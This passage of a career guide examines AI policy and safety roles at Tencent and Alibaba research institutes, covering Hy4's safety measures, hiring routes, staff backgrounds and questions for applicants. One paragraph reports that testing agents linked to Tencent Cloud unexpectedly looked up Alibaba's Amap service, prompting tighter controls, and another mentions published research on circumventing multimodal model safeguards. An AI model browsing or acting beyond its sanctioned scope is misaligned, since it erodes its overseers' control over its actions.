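Tencent publishes a page of Responsible AI Principles. It promises that AI will serve humanity and that Tencent will manage the risks of misuse and of harm to privacy, data security and fairness. The company also promises to set "safety red lines", explain to users what AI can and cannot do, and contribute to technical standards. The page does not mention TRI or specify where the red lines are, who draws them or what happens if a team crosses one.

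The safety measures for Hy4, Tencent's newest large model, are far more specific. Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on November 4 with an emphasis on cybersecurity and biological safety. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company removed training data on how to write code that exploits security flaws, take software apart to see how it works, and test a system by breaking into it. Tencent said it had kept the model's defensive abilities. BigGo Finance reports that Tencent also said Hy4 was far below the threshold for high biological risk, because the model could not turn basic knowledge of biology into instructions someone could follow.

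Tencent released Hy4's weights on November 20, along with a system card. The card covers the evaluation methods, results and known risks, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026). For sixteen days after the launch, outsiders had to trust the company's summary. The licence allows anyone to modify the model, and TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) notes that Tencent supplied resources for further training. Someone with enough data and computing power could therefore try to teach Hy4 the skills that Tencent left out. This is probably harder than getting around a model's refusals, but Tencent can't prevent it once people have downloaded the weights.

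In its announcement, Tencent credits the safeguards to Tencent Hy, the team that builds the model, and names no individual. The company's own security specialists ran the tests, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on Reuters. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, warned at a symposium that AI's cyber and biological abilities would reach a point "where they can actually cause harm", and said that open-source companies in particular must take safety seriously.

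In September, Tencent vice president and editor-in-chief Zhu Dianjun gave a broader account, telling a forum in Jinan how the company protects its models and agents (Zhao, 2026, *腾讯朱殿君*). He said engineers isolate training data to keep it from leaking, run models on hardware that protects users' privacy, and filter the models' inputs and outputs. They also limit what each agent may do, require permission for each tool it uses, and record its actions. Zhu credited technical and security teams, and Zhao's report does not mention TRI.

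TRI may still have had some influence. It had worked with the Hunyuan model team on the 2024 safety report, and companies rarely credit their policy researchers in product announcements. But there are simpler explanations for what Tencent did with Hy4. A series of AI-driven cyberattacks had alarmed people around the world, and a month earlier a Chinese competitor, Moonshot AI, had limited the hacking abilities of its newest model.

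In October, Tencent disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had behaved unexpectedly. While browsing the web, agents linked to Tencent Cloud had looked up information on Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. Tencent said that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and that an internal review had found no sign of deliberate targeting. Tencent promised to control agents' internet access more tightly and to increase monitoring, according to InternetUA. An incident like this can change a company's procedures within weeks, which a research report seldom does.

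Fu Hongyu's role on the ethics committee connects Alibaba's policy research to its models, at least formally. It is unclear whether the company's ethics reviewers have ever delayed or changed a Qwen release, which would be good evidence that the connection matters. Even AAIG has no obvious authority over the Qwen team, which has its own guardrail model and does not need AAIG's.

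## What jobs are there, who gets them, and when is one worth taking?

There is very little public information about hiring at TRI, AliResearch or AAIG, and ordinary web searches find no vacancies at them. The companies' own recruitment sites may list some, and either company may have postdoctoral posts or visiting schemes that it doesn't promote widely. Outsiders can learn who gets in mostly from staff biographies and the author lists of papers.

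### Posts that the companies advertise

Tencent opened its 2026 internships to students at every level who graduate between September 2026 and December 2027. It offered more than 10,000 places in six categories: technology, product, design, marketing, content and operations, and functional roles. None is policy research. If TRI takes interns through this call, they probably count as functional roles, which at a Chinese company usually means legal, finance and personnel work.

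Alibaba's spring 2025 programme had more than 3,000 internships, nearly half of them centred on AI, according to Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Alibaba ramps up talent search, employment for smart tech edge* (2025). That is encouraging for an engineer, but the figures don't show whether there are openings in policy.

The closest match for a policy applicant is an internship with Tencent's lawyers. Three such advertisements are online, all of them on job sites that Tencent doesn't run:

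- **Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai, undated.** In Tencent's *Legal Intern (Start ASAP)*, the duties are drafting contracts, handling escalated complaints, assessing legal risk, and following policy and legal trends in the internet industry.
- **Tokyo, March 2026.** Tencent's *Overseas Legal Counsel Intern 106850* (2026) requires a law degree and working Chinese, Japanese and English. The intern helps with contracts and disputes and researches data protection and privacy.
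- **Paris, July 2026.** Tencent's *Legal Intern, Cloud* (2026) is for someone to support the cloud business's international legal and compliance work under a senior lawyer.

These posts are not at TRI, though the first one's work on policy trends overlaps with TRI's. Tencent has run a separate summer scheme for students from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. In 2024 it planned 50 places, mostly in Shenzhen, for two to three months.

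### Who works in the policy institutes

TRI has had close ties to Tencent's legal department from the start. The institute's chairman, Leon Guo, is a law graduate who joined Tencent in 2002 and later oversaw legal affairs and public policy. HKUST's *Mr. Kaitian GUO (Leon Guo)* credits him with leading the institute's formation. Its dean, Jason Si, has a doctorate from Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, where Guo also studied. An older biography, FOSI's *Jason Si*, also lists Si as Tencent's vice general legal counsel. Moving from the legal team to TRI therefore seems plausible, although none of the available biographies shows a junior lawyer doing so.

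Sam Cai came to Tencent from government and already knew how officials write rules. Before becoming vice director of TRI's Cyberlaw Center, Cai worked at the industry ministry and at the China Academy for Telecommunications Research, the forerunner of CAICT. The International Institute of Communications' *Sam Cai*, which is undated and probably quite old, says Cai helped draft telecommunications laws and internet regulations and represented China in trade negotiations. Cai also has master's degrees from Korea and France and once gave a keynote speech in English to the World Trade Organization.

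Gu Dengchen, the Alibaba co-author of the 2024 draft on global AI governance, followed a similar path, spending ten years at a government-affiliated think tank. From 2020 Gu worked in trust and safety at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and in Alibaba's public policy division. *Gu Dengchen*, a page from CISS at Tsinghua University, lists Gu as director of AliResearch's Policy and Regulation Research Center, with a first degree in management and a master's in law.

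Cao Jianfeng is the best example of someone who stayed for a long time and then left. He was a research fellow at TRI from 2015 to 2026 and is now an associate professor at Shenzhen University, according to Berggruen Institute's *Jianfeng Cao*. World Economic Forum's *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*, written while he was at Tencent, lists affiliations with three universities and a large number of papers and articles, which prepared him for the move whether or not he intended it. He has a doctorate in law from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, but it is unclear whether he finished it before he joined TRI. A law graduate would want to know that before spending four years on a doctorate.

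Cao took his research with him when he left Tencent. In May 2026 Shenzhen University Law School announced his article in the *German Law Journal* on value alignment, a subject TRI had covered in its 2024 safety report. Cao argues that Chinese governance relies too much on enforcement after the fact, and that developers should have to include an alignment assessment in their regulatory filings, which would be a new burden on companies like Tencent. The article is in the journal's 2025 volume, so he probably wrote much of it while Tencent still employed him. If so, TRI's researchers have at least some freedom to recommend stricter rules.

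People without a law degree can also get these jobs. Aileen Wang analysed Chinese economic policy for investors at Thomson Reuters before becoming deputy director of AliResearch's strategic research centre. The World Economic Forum's undated page *Aileen Wang* describes that job as managing relations with international organisations and research institutions. *Junfeng Dai*, a speaker page for the American electronics trade show CES, lists Dai as a "senior expert" at AliResearch who studies the AI industry and also represents ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing AI models.

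This is a small sample of successful people. Conferences and universities publish biographies of people they want to show off, so someone who left TRI after a frustrating year wouldn't appear. Most of these people were also well into their careers when their biographies were written. The sample shows that the institutes value experience in government and law, but it can't show an applicant's chances or what the institutes want from a new graduate.

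### What the work involves

A policy researcher at either company mostly reads, writes and talks to people. Cao led the planning and writing of more than a dozen industry reports at TRI and spoke regularly at AI conferences. Fu Hongyu, who directs AliResearch's AI Governance Center, has written reports on generative AI and on AI security as a global public good, as well as journal articles on impact assessment and transparency. The University of Hong Kong also credits Fu as a co-author of a draft AI law that a group of experts proposed for China. Junior colleagues presumably do the less visible work, such as comparing foreign laws, interviewing product teams, checking figures and preparing slides for visitors.

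AAIG does machine learning work and publishes papers and models. *YuFeng-XGuard* lists nine core contributors, which suggests how large a project team is. A member of such a team might define risk categories, build training data, train a model and then try to break it. The lab's researchers also write about attacks. Ranjie Duan, whose Hugging Face profile shows membership of the Alibaba-AAIG group, has published on how to get round the safeguards of models that handle images as well as text. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists several of these papers with many co-authors, including two of the nine YuFeng-XGuard contributors.

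Duan's profile also shows an update to a set of "SAEs" for a small Qwen model. These are presumably sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to separate a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The lab's interests may therefore go beyond screening content, although one update is weak evidence.

### Two applicants

TRI and AliResearch both suit a law graduate who is fluent in Chinese and English, but AAIG doesn't. AliResearch's AI Governance Center is the closer fit for someone who wants to work only on AI, while TRI would suit someone who is happy to spend half the year on copyright or employment. TRI's May 2026 forum on AI and work, co-organised by HKU Faculty of Law, is a good guide to what TRI's researchers currently care about.

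The graduate should bring a short piece of writing that a busy official or manager could use. One good subject is the draft Chinese standard under which more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. If a company tests 200 prompts and 182 answers pass, the model clears the threshold with 91 percent. But the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 88 percent. In a two-page memo, the graduate could explain this, ask who decides what counts as acceptable, and propose a larger test. The memo would show legal judgement and enough technical understanding to talk to engineers, and many applicants with law degrees could not write it.

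No opening is advertised, so the graduate will have to approach people. Sensible choices are researchers who have written on the same subject and the universities where Si, Fu and their colleagues hold posts. A legal internship at Tencent is a reasonable second choice, as long as the graduate would find it useful even if it never led to a job at TRI.

The other applicant is a doctoral student in machine learning who works on language model safety. This student should look at AAIG and at the Qwen team, which built its own guardrail. AAIG seems better for publishing on attacks and defences, while the Qwen team is better for changing how the main model behaves.

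Much of the preparation is the same for both teams. *YuFeng-XGuard* and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) cite many of the same public resources, including two open moderation tools, WildGuard and PolyGuard, and two sets of human judgements about safe and unsafe answers, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. A student who knows these well can discuss either team's results in an interview.

A small experiment would be even better. YuFeng-XGuard's scoring rule can miss a text that falls between two risk categories. The student could download the 0.6-billion-parameter version, add up the probabilities of all the unsafe categories instead, and measure how many more harmful texts the model catches and how many more harmless ones it blocks. This is a few days' work on one graphics card. The student would learn how the system fails either way, and could send the result to Jinfeng Li, the paper's corresponding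 author, if the change helps.

### What 80,000 Hours makes of these roles

The most direct career advice on these institutes comes from *China-related AI safety and governance*, published by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their work. It lists policy research at Tencent and Alibaba as one route into advising Chinese AI companies, and describes the institutes as, in effect, their companies' external policy "voice". It also notes that both companies are publicly listed and so face more pressure than private ones to show social responsibility. That is true, but a company can relieve this pressure either by publishing a good report or by making a safer product.

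80,000 Hours warns that some of these roles could look good for the world while mostly helping the company succeed, which could undermine safety efforts. It adds that outsiders can rarely tell which teams have the resources and senior managers' support to achieve anything. Someone might need years to build a network before an incident makes the company willing to listen.

More generally, 80,000 Hours expects the typical person working on China and AI to have little impact. To have a large effect, a person must be in the right position at the right time and have the judgement to use it. AI must also turn out to matter as much as people fear, and the coordination problems must be solvable but not resolve on their own. 80,000 Hours thinks this combination is unlikely, but still recommends the path to people who fit it well because the rare successes could matter enormously.

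80,000 Hours calls its review "a shallow investigation", and it covers the two institutes in only a few sentences. Its estimate that about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on coordination between China and the West dates from 2021. Its warning about company interests is still sound because the companies pay the researchers, but that isn't reason enough to turn down a specific offer without asking about the team.

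For technical safety work, the guide names Alibaba's Qwen team and Tencent's Hunyuan team but not AAIG. It recommends these jobs only under managers who already take the risks seriously, because changing attitudes from below is hard. It also warns that a safety researcher may simply help the company build more powerful AI faster. That concern applies less to work on guardrails, which add little to a model's abilities, than to work on training the model itself.

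### Other employers

Someone who wants to influence Chinese AI policy has several alternatives. The table's entries on independence are judgements, and those on language and citizenship mostly follow 80,000 Hours.

| Employer | Access to officials | Independence | Language | Citizenship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy institute | Consultations, standards groups, personal contacts | Staff represent the company | Strong Chinese, with English for foreign partners | Rarely a formal requirement |
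| State-linked think tank | Often direct, through a parent ministry | Free of any one company but tied to the state | Strong Chinese | Chinese citizenship matters a great deal |
| University policy department | Often direct, through senior professors | More choice of subject, within political limits | Strong Chinese, with English for journals | Matters most where the work is close to government |
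| Company compliance team | Mostly about filings and inspections | Staff serve the company but can point to the law | Strong Chinese, with local languages abroad | Rarely a formal requirement |

80,000 Hours says state-linked think tanks such as CAICT typically prefer a first degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering to one in the humanities, ideally from a leading Chinese university and followed by a postgraduate degree in public policy. A Chinese law graduate may find it easier to get a job at the company institutes, since at least five of the people from TRI and AliResearch described above have law degrees.

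University researchers can also work with companies. HKU's *Jingyu Wang* (2025) lists Wang Jingyu, who wrote the 2024 draft with Gu, as an economist and assistant professor at Tsinghua. Wang worked on Alibaba's policy paper without being employed by Alibaba. This arrangement is probably better for a researcher who values independence, though professors who rely on a company for data or money also have reason to avoid criticizing it.

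Compliance work is less glamorous than policy research but may do more for safety. A compliance lawyer who says that a model will fail its security assessment gives managers an immediate reason to fix it. 80,000 Hours reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer, has advertised such work under the title "AGI Legal Counsel", and that applicants need some technical fluency as well as legal expertise. However, a compliance team deals with the risks that the law covers, so if the rules barely cover loss of control, the team will probably spend little time on it.

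Foreigners have better chances in technical work. China introduced the K visa in October 2025 to make it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to come and stay. Some research employers also recruit openly from abroad:

- The Shanghai AI Laboratory included "trustworthy AI" in its worldwide call of June 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025).
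- A think tank at ShanghaiTech University that studies AI, education and global governance was recruiting that December, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *ShanghaiTech University recruiting global research talent* (2025) reports.
- Microsoft Research Asia's *Research Intern for Social Computing Group* offers two to four places in Beijing on subjects that include value alignment, AI safety and copyright. It would suit the doctoral student, and perhaps a lawyer who can code.

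### Working abroad afterwards

A few years at Tencent or Alibaba could rule you out of some jobs in the United States. Only American citizens can get a US security clearance, and significant ties to China can disqualify them. 80,000 Hours cites Helen Toner, an expert on China and AI at Georgetown University, who has suggested that long stays in China or close contact with Chinese nationals could make a clearance harder to get. Most think tank jobs don't require a clearance, but an employer may still be wary.

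How much past work in China counts against someone in American government vetting depends largely on what they did there. Matthew Pottinger reported from Beijing for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* and later became US deputy national security adviser. 80,000 Hours expects former journalists for foreign media to have an easier time than people who worked for organisations linked to the Chinese government. Work at a private technology company falls between the two, and a post that involves advising Chinese ministries would look worse to a vetting officer than one testing chatbots.

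Working for a company under American trade restrictions could also complicate a later career, according to 80,000 Hours, which names Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of what it calls Chinese military companies, and it added Tencent in January 2025. Applicants may want to check the current lists for both Tencent and Alibaba.

Chinese applicants also face limits at home. More than six months of study abroad may rule them out of certain public sector jobs, such as police posts. So a law graduate who takes a foreign master's degree to impress TRI could lose some government options, although Tencent did hire Sam Cai, who has two foreign degrees.

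### Questions to ask before accepting an offer

A candidate with an offer can find out much more than an outsider can. These questions are worth asking, preferably of someone who has left the team as well as of the manager:

- Which unit will employ me, who manages it, and does that manager also handle government relations?
- Who reads a report before publication, and what did they last ask someone to remove?
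- Can you describe a product decision that changed because of this team's research?
- May I publish under my own name, disagree with the company's position, and hold a university affiliation?
- For a technical post, which models can I test before release, and who decides whether to fix what I find?
- How much of my time will go to serious misuse and loss of control, and how much to content rules or marketing?
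- Will I handle confidential government material, and would that restrict my travel or later employment?
- Does the contract have a non-compete clause, and does it cover universities and think tanks?
- Where did the last few people who left this team go?

The question about a changed product decision is probably the most revealing. A manager who can give a specific example, with the product's name and a date, is probably offering a job with more influence over products than a manager who talks about the company's commitment to responsible AI.
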